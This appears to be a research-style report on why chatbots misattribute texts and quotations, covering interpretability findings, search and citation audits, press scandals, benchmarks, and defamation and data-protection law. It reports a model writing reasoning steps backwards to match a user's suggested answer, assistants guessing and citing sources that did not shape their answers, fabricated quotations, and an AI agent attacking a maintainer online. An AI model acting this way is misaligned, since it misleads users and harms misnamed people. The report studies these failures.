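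Reasoning written before an answer can be misleading too. The researchers gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate, and told it what answer the user had reached by hand. The model wrote out steps that led to the user's answer, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate number that would fit. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the steps changed to match. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match the computation, so stated reasoning isn't always wrong. But if a librarian asks who wrote a text and adds "I think this is by Dell", the model may list clues chosen to fit Dell.

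The underlying problem, described in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), is that a model's explanation of an earlier answer comes from a new computation that has the answer as part of its input. That computation may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may construct a plausible story from the answer alone. Reading more explanations can't show which happened, because both processes can produce the same words.

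Models may have limited access to their own activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activity and asked the model about its internal state. The models could sometimes answer accurately, though the paper warns that the setting is unnatural. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such reports may show only that the model detects something unusual. Neither paper shows that a model can explain why it named Harrow and not Dell.

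Suppose the chatbot tells the librarian, "The dry wit points to Ines Harrow." She can check whether the paragraph is witty and whether Harrow's essays are witty in the same way. If so, she has some evidence for Harrow, regardless of how the model arrived at the name, though the evidence is weak if Dell is equally dry.

She can partly test whether the wit led the model to the name by editing the text. She could write one version that flattens the jokes but keeps the tide mills, and another that keeps the jokes but changes the subject, then ask about each in a new session. If the model names Harrow for the first version but not the second, the explanation was probably wrong about the cause. She would need several versions of each kind, since any rewrite changes more than one thing. A bad explanation isn't a good reason to reject the name, since Piper got correct names with nonsensical reasons.

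### From names to passages

Unlike the Karpathy question, which names an author and asks for a title, the librarian's question gives a paragraph and asks who wrote it. The model's known-name features may therefore have no author to respond to until it has started to settle on one, so something else would have to suppress its tendency to decline. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that both familiar topics and familiar people can do this. If so, a model that has learned a lot about tide mills from Dell's book might answer the question about Harrow's paragraph without recognizing anything in it as hers, though no one seems to have tested this.

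Tracing such an answer would also be harder. The method Lindsey and colleagues used doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. This limitation matters more when the evidence is a habit of style spread over a paragraph than when it is a two-word name. Hicke and Mimno found that word order matters a great deal when models identify a writer from 20 to 50 words, so an explanation would have to cover how the model combines words as well as which words it responds to.

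The few studies that come closer to the librarian's question don't use ordinary chatbots. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) examines encoders, which turn text into numbers for comparison and don't write answers. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) trains models specifically to name the author of a literary passage from its style. Such training can change how a model does the task. Hicke and Mimno's model, for example, stopped favoring famous writers after fine-tuning. The results may therefore not explain why an ordinary chatbot answers "Martin Dell".

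## Audits of assistants that search or cite documents

A chatbot with a search tool can look up the librarian's paragraph and copy Ines Harrow's name from the magazine's page, which could prevent a false attribution.

But the search can go wrong in several ways. The assistant may find no match and guess a name anyway. It may find the paragraph on the quotations site instead of in the magazine. It may find the right page but take the wrong name from it, perhaps Martin Dell's if the essay mentions him. If it is working from a long document, such as a scan of the whole magazine, it may answer correctly but cite a passage that doesn't support the answer.

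### Excerpts that a search engine could find

*How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports a test that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran soon after OpenAI launched its search product that year. Researchers took ten quotes from each of 20 publishers and asked ChatGPT where each came from. They chose only quotes for which an ordinary search engine listed the source article among its top three results. ChatGPT's answer was partly or completely wrong for 153 of the 200 quotes, and it expressed doubt only seven times.

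Forty of the quotes came from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search program using robots.txt, a file that asks automated programs to stay off a site. Blocking can't explain most of the errors, because even if ChatGPT got all 40 of those quotes wrong, it would still have gotten 113 of the other 160 wrong.

Blocking may still affect who gets the credit. *The New York Times* had blocked OpenAI's programs. ChatGPT credited a quote from a *Times* report about an endangered whale to DMS Retail, a website that had copied the whole article without naming its source. If Harrow's magazine blocked search programs and the quotations site didn't, an assistant might find only the page that credits Dell.

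Other wrong answers named well-known publications. ChatGPT credited a letter in the *Orlando Sentinel* to *Time* and a *Washington Post* article to *The New York Times*. When the researchers asked about the *Post* article again, ChatGPT gave the right answer with a working link. These errors look like guesses made after a failed search, but the audit doesn't show what ChatGPT searched for or which pages it found.

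In March 2025, the Tow Center published a larger audit, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in CJR. The Tow Center gave 200 article excerpts to each of eight search tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in 15 answers and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited 115 excerpts to the wrong source.

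Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered, although none of the publishers had blocked its search program. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Kalai and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess without searching.

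Even a correct identification could come with a useless link. Grok 3's answers to 200 prompts included 154 citations that led to error pages. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee accuracy either. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the ten *Chronicle* excerpts.

The researchers ran each query only once, so the figures for individual tools are rough. OpenAI called the 2024 audit an atypical test of its product, which is fair, since most people don't paste in a passage and ask where it came from, though the librarian does. A bigger limitation for her is that the tools weren't asked for the author's name in either audit, so they could get full marks without finding it.

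### Quotes credited to the wrong speaker

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined how assistants use sources when answering questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from these broadcasters rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%, including missing sources, sources that didn't support the claim, and claims about sources that nobody could verify.

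Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. It often wrote that a claim came from a particular broadcaster but linked to a different source or to nothing. The journalists found such false or unverifiable attributions in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

The wording of the questions may have contributed. Each began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed it only by mentioning the broadcaster, without using its reporting. If so, Gemini turned a name in the question into a false credit in its answer, much as GPT-4 accepted false claims about which judge had dissented.

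The study also found significant problems with the direct quotes in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained them. Perplexity's answer about a strike in Birmingham quoted a city council spokesperson, but the BBC could not find the quote anywhere. ChatGPT said that Justin Trudeau had denounced a "stupid trade war", when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he called the trade war stupid, so ChatGPT may have turned their paraphrase into a quotation.

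An assistant can also find the right page but name the wrong person. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, described a minerals deal with the United States as "balanced and fair". ChatGPT credited the words to Volodymyr Zelensky, even though the article it cited named Svyrydenko. Zelensky is more famous than Svyrydenko, but a single case can't show that fame was the reason for the error. The EBU doesn't report how many of the faulty quotes had the wrong speaker and how many had the wrong words.

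The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a larger set that included local questions. The raters knew their own organizations' coverage well, which helped them spot false attributions. But they worked for broadcasters that want more control over how assistants use their content, so they may have marked more strictly than outsiders would.

### How long the figures last

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, when 51% of answers to its own questions had a significant problem of any kind. That share fell to 37% in mid-2025, though Gemini's sourcing barely changed. The comparison covers only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and the questions and methods differed slightly. The improvement is more impressive because the second round used free versions of three assistants that the BBC had previously tested in paid versions.

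No one seems to have repeated the full study in 2026. When the EBU called for rules on AI and news that July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. By then, the companies had replaced the models behind these assistants.

A more recent test gave better results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Rejecting a false story is a different task from crediting a real quote to the right person, but the result is a reason to treat the 2025 error rates as historical and to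 assess chatbots and search summaries separately in any new audit.

### Correct answers with the wrong evidence

Web audits can't easily separate bad searching from bad citing. A test that supplies the documents removes most of this difficulty. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models page images from 711 PDFs that averaged about 41 pages. The models had to answer 1,897 questions and draw a box around each piece of evidence, such as a paragraph or a table.

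To decide which evidence mattered, the team hid each piece in turn and asked a strong model the question again. If that model could no longer answer correctly, they labelled the hidden piece crucial. The main score gives credit for an answer only if it meets two conditions:

- the answer scores at least 4 out of 5 for correctness
- the cited evidence scores at least 4 out of 5 for supporting the answer, or the boxes locate at least 60% of the crucial pieces

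| Model | Average answer score, out of 100 | Correct answer with acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro but met both conditions less than a quarter as often. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the first averages marks and the second counts successes, but the gap is so large that many of Qwen's correct answers must have had bad citations. Citations of the wrong page or the wrong part of a page caused 35–52% of failures, while imprecise boxes caused only 1–5%. The remaining failures were wrong answers.

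The models probably found many of these answers in the documents but cited the wrong place, because the team had discarded questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without any document. Stronger models may still have known some of the remaining answers. The ranking is less certain because the team used Gemini models to help collect the evidence, which may have favored what Gemini models tend to cite, and because Qwen3-VL-235B graded the answers, including its own.

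None of this tested authorship directly. But in a scan of Harrow's magazine, the wrong part of a page could be an essay under someone else's byline. Asking the model for the exact words that support its answer might make such errors easier to catch. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) describes a system that asks for these words, then uses them to find the right region of the page.

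### Citations that had no part in the answer

A citation can support an answer and still mislead a reader about where the answer came from. Suppose the chatbot's training has already made it likely to name Dell as the author of any text about tide mills. It searches, finds a page that credits the paragraph to him, and links to it. The librarian would assume that the model named Dell because of the page, when it would have named him anyway.

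Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also influenced the claim. They looked for unfaithful citations by testing Command-R+, a model built to answer from supplied documents, on questions people had typed into a search engine.

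The model first answered each question from five retrieved documents and cited some of them. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. For instance, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and when they repeated the question, the model cited that text as a source.

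A matching phrase in a text on roughly the right subject was often enough for the model to cite it. When the model gave the same answer again, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document came from an unrelated question, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited in the worst condition, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Some of the altered documents may also have influenced the answers. When the model received only the altered document, it produced the original phrase 14–21% of the time, compared with at least 30% when it received documents it had originally cited. The experiment tested one older model, and no one can see directly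 whether the model answered from its weights and looked for support afterwards.

The researchers suggest that a system could list "model memory" as a source when an answer comes from the model's weights. The librarian could then treat "Martin Dell (model memory)" as a guess. But the model would have to identify correctly where its answer came from, and its explanations of its own answers are often unreliable.

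### Author labels and famous names

The name attached to a document can also affect whether a model cites it. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that each came with ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. Each document had a label identifying its author as a human or a language model, and some labels were false.

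In one test, humans had written all the documents, and only the labels changed. When the useful document was labelled "human" and the others "LLM", 69.1% of GPT-4's citations pointed to the useful document. Swapping the labels lowered that share to 65.8%. For Llama 3, it fell from 57.4% to 45.7%. Across the main tests, labelling the useful document as human-written improved the accuracy or completeness of citations by 3 to 18 percentage points. The preference for human authorship also appeared when the labels gave random personal names instead of the word "human".

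These are old models, and the version of GPT-4 dates from 2023. The experiment also compared humans with AI rather than with other humans, so it doesn't show whether an assistant would cite a page by Dell over an equally good one by Harrow. Researchers could test that by attaching a famous name and an unknown one to the same documents.

Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, worry about this kind of favoritism in scholarship. They argue that careless authors cite famous figures and overlook the original sources, which credits the wrong people and shows a poor grasp of the subject. The harm falls mainly on groups whose work is already cited less than it deserves, including women and less established researchers. Radu and Rocher conclude that researchers who use text from a language model must check that it credits every idea to its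 original author.

This argument is about scholarly practice and doesn't measure how often models make such errors. The closed-book tests support part of it, since models did much better with Dickens than with Smollett or Marie Corelli. The search audits gave more mixed results. *Time* and Zelensky received credit that belonged to less famous sources, but DMS Retail received credit that belonged to *The New York Times*. With search, the original author can lose credit to whoever has the most accessible copy, famous or not.

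### Compared with answering from memory

Search should help most with obscure works. Even a paper with two citations usually lists its authors at the top of the page, so a model that opens the page doesn't need to have learned their names. Repeating the test by Zhong and colleagues with search turned on would show how many errors remain, but no one seems to have published such a test.

Giving a model the documents can also keep it from inventing sources. Command-R+ never cited a document outside the five it had received, whereas models working from memory invented more than half of the references in the test by Topaz and colleagues. Open web search was less effective at preventing invented sources in early 2025. Grok 3, for example, gave broken links.

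Search can't reliably correct an error that most web pages repeat, such as attributing to Voltaire a sentence that Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote. It also can't find a text that was never published, such as a confidential peer review, so the model must either decline to name an author or guess from the style and subject.

Links can also discourage checking. The librarian has an obvious reason to check when a chatbot gives the name "Martin Dell" with no source, but if the name comes with a link, she may assume that someone has already confirmed it. She should open the page, find the exact sentence and read the byline above it. If the page is a copy or a collection of quotations, she still needs to find the original.

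## Answers about real people: benchmarks, press cases and lawsuits

Suppose an editor asks a chatbot for a short biography of Martin Dell, and the answer wrongly lists "Two Clocks" among his essays. The editor never asked who wrote the essay, but got the same misattribution that the librarian risked getting. A summary of somebody's views can be wrong for the same reason, because it depends on what that person wrote or said. An employer checking what a job applicant has published may also get another person's articles, or titles that nobody wrote.

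These errors may be harder to notice than a wrong answer to "Who wrote this?" because a biography makes many claims at once. If Dell's birthplace and best-known book are right, the editor has little reason to doubt that Dell wrote the essay.

### How one invented quotation reached print

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular Python plotting library, blogged about an AI agent that had attacked him online after he rejected its code. The technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute on February 13. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the story quoted Shambaugh as predicting on his blog that the boundary between human intent and machine output "will grow harder to trace". That sentence does not appear in the blog, and Shambaugh had never spoken to Ars Technica.

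Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the story, took responsibility in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*. He had tried to extract exact quotations for his outline with an experimental tool built on Claude Code. The tool refused to process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. 404 Media reports that he was ill and in a hurry, and mistook ChatGPT's paraphrase for Shambaugh's words. The paraphrase then went into the article as a direct quotation.

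In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh had guessed instead that a chatbot made up something plausible after failing to open his blog, which blocks AI programs. If Edwards is right, ChatGPT had the whole post in its input, so neither a gap in its weights nor a failed search explains the error. ChatGPT's reply isn't public, so it's unclear whether the model presented the sentence as a quotation or as a paraphrase that Edwards then put in quotation marks.

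Ars Technica pulled the story that same Friday. Two days later, it admitted in an *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that Edwards lost his job. Comparing the quotations with the blog post would have exposed the problem in minutes. Another false quotation attributed to Shambaugh a warning that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". He pointed out that this quotation was itself now in the record under his name.

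### A book, some experts and a reading list

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of what is real, came out on May 12, 2026. A week later, *The New York Times* reported that it contained false quotations. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth* that 26 quotations failed checking, in a book that had more than 400 citations and had gone through five rounds of editing.

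The quotations the *Times* examined were wrong in several ways. FlowingData's *Book about Future of Truth contains generated quotes* (2026) reports that the technology journalist Kara Swisher denied ever saying a line that compared a language model to a mirror. NDTV's *Book About 'AI Truth' Exposed For Containing Fake AI-Hallucinated Quotes* describes a passage, credited to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, that calls emotions "how we construct truth". Barrett said it misrepresented her views. Rosenbaum cited a book by the writer Meredith Broussard for a remark she had made in a radio interview. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre included several words he hadn't used, though he thought it represented him fairly.

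Only some of these attributions are fully fabricated. Broussard's remark was attributed to the right person but the wrong source, which would have done her little harm. The remark attributed to Barrett would have done more, because readers would have believed that she, a scientist, held views she rejects.

Rosenbaum used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and writes that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. By Rosenbaum's account, editors caught obvious errors, such as dead links, but missed some that read smoothly. This is plausible, because fact-checkers often assume that an author has copied a direct quotation word for word. But Rosenbaum has a reputation to repair, and confirming the account would take the original chat records. In the same essay, Rosenbaum asks ChatGPT for OpenAI's position on truth and prints the reply credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI",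 although a chatbot's answer isn't a company statement.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has found invented quotations attributed to its staff, as well as staff members who don't exist. In June 2025, the news site WinBuzzer quoted EFF's Corynne McSherry from an article she never wrote, with a broken link. It then repeated the quotation in two more stories. Its editor admitted the quotations were bogus and blamed the AI tools he used for research and citations. Each repetition gave search tools another page that seemed to confirm the quotation.

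A year later, EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today, which has no connection with *USA Today*, had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. EFF tried to contact the site. On June 9, 2026, the site ran a story quoting "Jared Cohen" as EFF's executive director. EFF has no executive director by that name. (A real Jared Cohen founded Google's Jigsaw unit, but he has never run EFF.) EFF complained that false quotations misstate its positions and damage trust in it. It could not say how the site had produced the names, so this case is weaker evidence about language models than the WinBuzzer one.

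In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* apologized for a summer reading list. According to EFF, 10 of the 15 recommended books had false titles and descriptions. The list attributed them to real novelists, crediting Isabel Allende, for example, with *Tidewater Dreams*, which she never wrote. A freelancer had used AI to compile the list for a syndicated supplement and had not checked it, though a bookseller's website would have shown that all ten books were fake.

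### Why cases can't show how common the error is

Nobody can calculate an error rate for ChatGPT or any other tool from these incidents. For the 26 bad quotations, nobody knows how many quotations the tools handled or how many errors Rosenbaum removed before publication. The Associated Press found a Wyoming reporter whose stories included AI-generated quotations from six people, but no one has counted the reporters who used the same tools and checked the results.

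The cases that become public are also unusual. Swisher is famous, and the *Times* could reach her by text message. EFF has staff who notice when its name appears in the news. If a chatbot made up a quotation from Ines Harrow for a newsletter, she might never hear of it. Press cases therefore tend to involve well-known victims, even though models make more errors about obscure people in closed-book tests. Irony also helps a case get coverage, since a wrong quotation in a book about truth or an article about a misbehaving AI makes a better story than one in a trade magazine.

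People invented and garbled quotations long before chatbots existed, as Evelyn Beatrice Hall's sentence shows, so a case needs an admission or a record of the chat to count as evidence about AI. Edwards, Rosenbaum and WinBuzzer's editor all made such admissions.

### Benchmarks of questions about people

A benchmark has a known number of questions, so its results can be expressed as rates. The best-known one about people is PersonQA, which OpenAI built from questions and publicly available facts. OpenAI reports accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model. On a software company's site, Anand collects these figures for GPT-4.5 and o4-mini. The last two columns below are calculated from them, assuming that both rates are shares of all the questions.

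| Model (2025) | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI reports SimpleQA errors as a share of all questions. In a table that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, right answers, errors and abstentions add up to 100%. But alby13 (2025), in *OpenAI's New o3 and o4-mini Models Show Mixed Results on Hallucination Tests*, describes PersonQA's hallucination rate as covering only the questions a model tries to answer. If that is correct, o4-mini's 48% rate means it was wrong on about 33% of all questions and gave no answer to 31%. GPT-4.5's figures hardly change, because it answered nearly everything. The same published hallucination rate can therefore imply quite different abstention rates, depending on whether it counts unanswered questions.

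Techzine reports that OpenAI's o3 made more claims overall, which produced both more true statements and more false ones, and that OpenAI did not know why.

These seem to be the latest published PersonQA scores, and all the models tested are long out of date. OpenAI's later documents use other tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 answered 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 52% incorrectly, and left about 4% unanswered. SimpleQA covers many subjects besides people, and its questions were chosen to be hard for the models of the time.

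Results look much better when a model can search. FActScore, a test of generated biographies, checks each claim in a biography separately. OpenAI ran it with browsing turned on and measured a hallucination rate of about 1% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for the worst of the five models tested. These percentages are shares of claims, so they can't be compared with the PersonQA figures. In a biography with 100 claims, they would mean about one false claim for gpt-5-thinking and six for the worst model. Even one false claim, such as that the person wrote something offensive, can do a lot of damage.

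None of these benchmarks reports attribution errors separately, and a wrong author counts the same as a wrong birth year. Someone could measure attribution errors with fairly little effort by counting the false claims in existing biographies that concern what a person wrote or said.

### Little-known people and shared names

Most of the people in these tests are well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, so the averages overstate accuracy for everyone else. When Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023, Wikipedia supported only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies, and accuracy was lower for rarer people. That was an early model without search, which should help only if there is something to find. If a person has no public profile, the model has only a name and perhaps a town to work from, and it may fill in the rest with details typical of other biographies.

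Shared names cause a different error, in which each statement may be true, but not of the same person. Jeffery Battle, who runs an aerospace education business, sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing's AI-assisted search had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been in prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. The summary described the businessman's career and followed directly with the other man's sentence. A judge sent the case to arbitration in 2024, so it produced no public ruling on whether Microsoft was liable.

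Companies have the same problem. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" for searches about the German publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond. People who searched with that word got an AI summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The summary had confused the publishers with other companies. The wording of the search may have contributed to the error.

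Chatbots can confuse writers who have the same or similar names. A chatbot asked about the lesser-known Martina Dell might list Martin Dell's book on tide mills among her publications, or credit him with her essays. Wang and Sun's experiments suggest that this confusion could arise in a model's weights. It can also arise during a search if the assistant takes two people's pages for one person's. Library catalogs distinguish such authors by adding birth dates or identification numbers, and users can include an employer or a field in their question. No benchmark appears to measure how often assistants merge people who share a name.

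### Three harms that the law treats differently

A person can be blamed for words they didn't write, as Barrett was, or lose credit for words they did write, as Harrow does when a chatbot names Dell. One answer can do both, since Dell may not want to be held responsible for Harrow's essay. A model can also expose someone who wrote anonymously by correctly naming them. Better attribution would reduce misplaced blame and lost credit but make exposure more common.

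Defamation law mainly addresses blame. A claimant generally has to show that somebody communicated a false and damaging statement about them to another person. An invented quotation can qualify if it would make people think worse of the supposed speaker. A harmless one usually won't, and neither will correctly naming an anonymous author, because the statement is true. Harrow would also have trouble using defamation law to recover credit for "Two Clocks", since saying that Dell wrote it doesn't insult her.

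The first American case to reach a judgment began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*, the suit alleged that ChatGPT produced a fake legal complaint that named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant and accused him of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is a tool and not a publisher, that nobody had believed the output, and that it had warned users about errors.

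A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out its three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen the warnings, and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He was a public figure, so he needed to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.
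- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

Walters had also argued that releasing a model known to hallucinate was negligent. The court replied that this standard would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it was. Claimants will likely respond that if a general warning is enough, a developer is never liable. Goldman makes a similar point about the disclaimers, but thinks the case was too weak to settle much.

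Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects the first ground to weaken as people come to trust chatbots more. A claimant in England and Wales would face a different obstacle, the Defamation Act 2013's requirement of serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when one person has read a statement and didn't believe it. The claimant may also struggle to prove how many people received the same false claim, because answers vary between users.

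### Claims against Google and Meta

The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is the furthest-reaching American claim still in progress. He had first sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, and he became an adviser to Meta on AI bias. In October he sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. He lists 22 statements by Google's AI from August to October 2025, including accusations of serious crimes, and says it cited invented sources to support them. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

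Google said publicly that the case mostly concerned errors by its older chatbot Bard, and that it had addressed those errors in 2023, as quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But the 22 statements all date from 2025. In court, Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, that its warnings made it unreasonable to rely on them, and that he had not shown actual malice.

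On July 24, 2026, the judge let the case go ahead. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, distinguished Walters's case because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while Starbuck needed only a possible claim at this early stage. The judge also gave weight to Starbuck's allegation that he had notified Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. OpenAI had received no such notice about Walters. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves the new questions about AI for later.

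Some of Starbuck's evidence is output saying the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI on these points while arguing that it constantly lied about him. Before any evidence was in, Adams declined to rule out that the AI could understand its own programming, but research on models' explanations gives little support for that idea. Unless the chatbot had access to Google's usage records, the exact user count is probably another hallucination.

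Unlike Walters, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric can point to readers who believed a false AI statement and acted on it, which gives it stronger evidence of loss. The company says Google's AI told people that the state's attorney general had sued it, which never happened. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had canceled contracts after seeing this in search results. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that, according to the complaint, none of the pages Google cited made the claim. A letter served with the complaint put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a federal judge found in January 2026 that Google had asked too late to move the case out of state court. The ruling did not address who should pay.

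A German court went further in June 2026, when the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating the false statements about the two publishers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own speech and found that the linked sources contained none of the alleged connections. Search engines usually have some protection because they point to pages that other people control. According to ASIS International (2026), Google argued that it wasn't responsible for the content, but the court held that the summaries did more than list links. Google is contesting the decision (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Because the publishers wanted the statements stopped, they did not need to prove their losses.

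If that reasoning stands, a company could not blame a linked page for a false attribution when its search summary invents a quotation that the page doesn't contain.

### Accuracy under data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong. "Martin Dell wrote this" is information about Dell, so in principle the duty covers a false attribution even if it flatters him.

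Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was and got the answer that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. He had committed no crime, but the answer correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. Noyb argued that a small warning about mistakes does not excuse a company from its duty of accuracy, and asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to remove the false output. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with web search. No decision on the complaint appears to be public.

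Holmen's complaint raises the question of what correcting a model would involve. Search may hide the false story by giving the model better pages to work from, but noyb says the false information could remain inside the system. In an earlier noyb case, about a public figure's wrong birthday, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date itself. Blocking also affects everyone who shares the name. Regulators don't fully agree on whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they don't, while the European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that it depends on the model. Even on Hamburg's view, a model's false answer about a named person can be personal data.

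Data protection law may also help anonymous writers who are identified. Linking an anonymous review to its writer is a use of personal data even if the name is right, so the writer could object that the company had no lawful basis for it. It is uncertain how regulators would apply this to a guess based on writing style, and the GDPR does not cover a private person who unmasks someone for purely household reasons.

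### The British right against false attribution

Section 84 of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people a right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. Dell would not have to show that the work was bad or that anyone thought less of him. The right lasts until 20 years after the person's death, so a dead novelist's estate could also use it.

In the best-known false attribution case, the politician and diarist Alan Clark won a claim in 1998 against the publisher of the London *Evening Standard*, which had run spoof diaries under his name and photograph. The paper had named the real writer in the introduction, but the judge found that many readers would still think Clark had written them. Someone suing over a chatbot's answer could cite the case to argue that a line of small print isn't enough to correct a false attribution.

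The section is hard to apply to chatbots. It covers people who issue copies to the public, or who communicate a work to the public while knowing, or having reason to believe, that the attribution is false. A chatbot's reply to one librarian may not count as either. A newspaper that prints an invented essay under Dell's name would be much easier to sue than the company whose model wrote it. The attributed text must also be a literary work, which probably includes a made-up column but may not include a made-up six-word remark. No British court appears to have ruled on a chatbot's false attribution.

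Section 84 protects the person wrongly named as the author, so it would not restore Harrow's credit. She has a separate right to be identified as the author when someone publishes her essay commercially or communicates it to the public, but only if she has already asserted that right in writing. A chatbot that tells the librarian "Dell wrote this" without reproducing the essay probably doesn't infringe that right.
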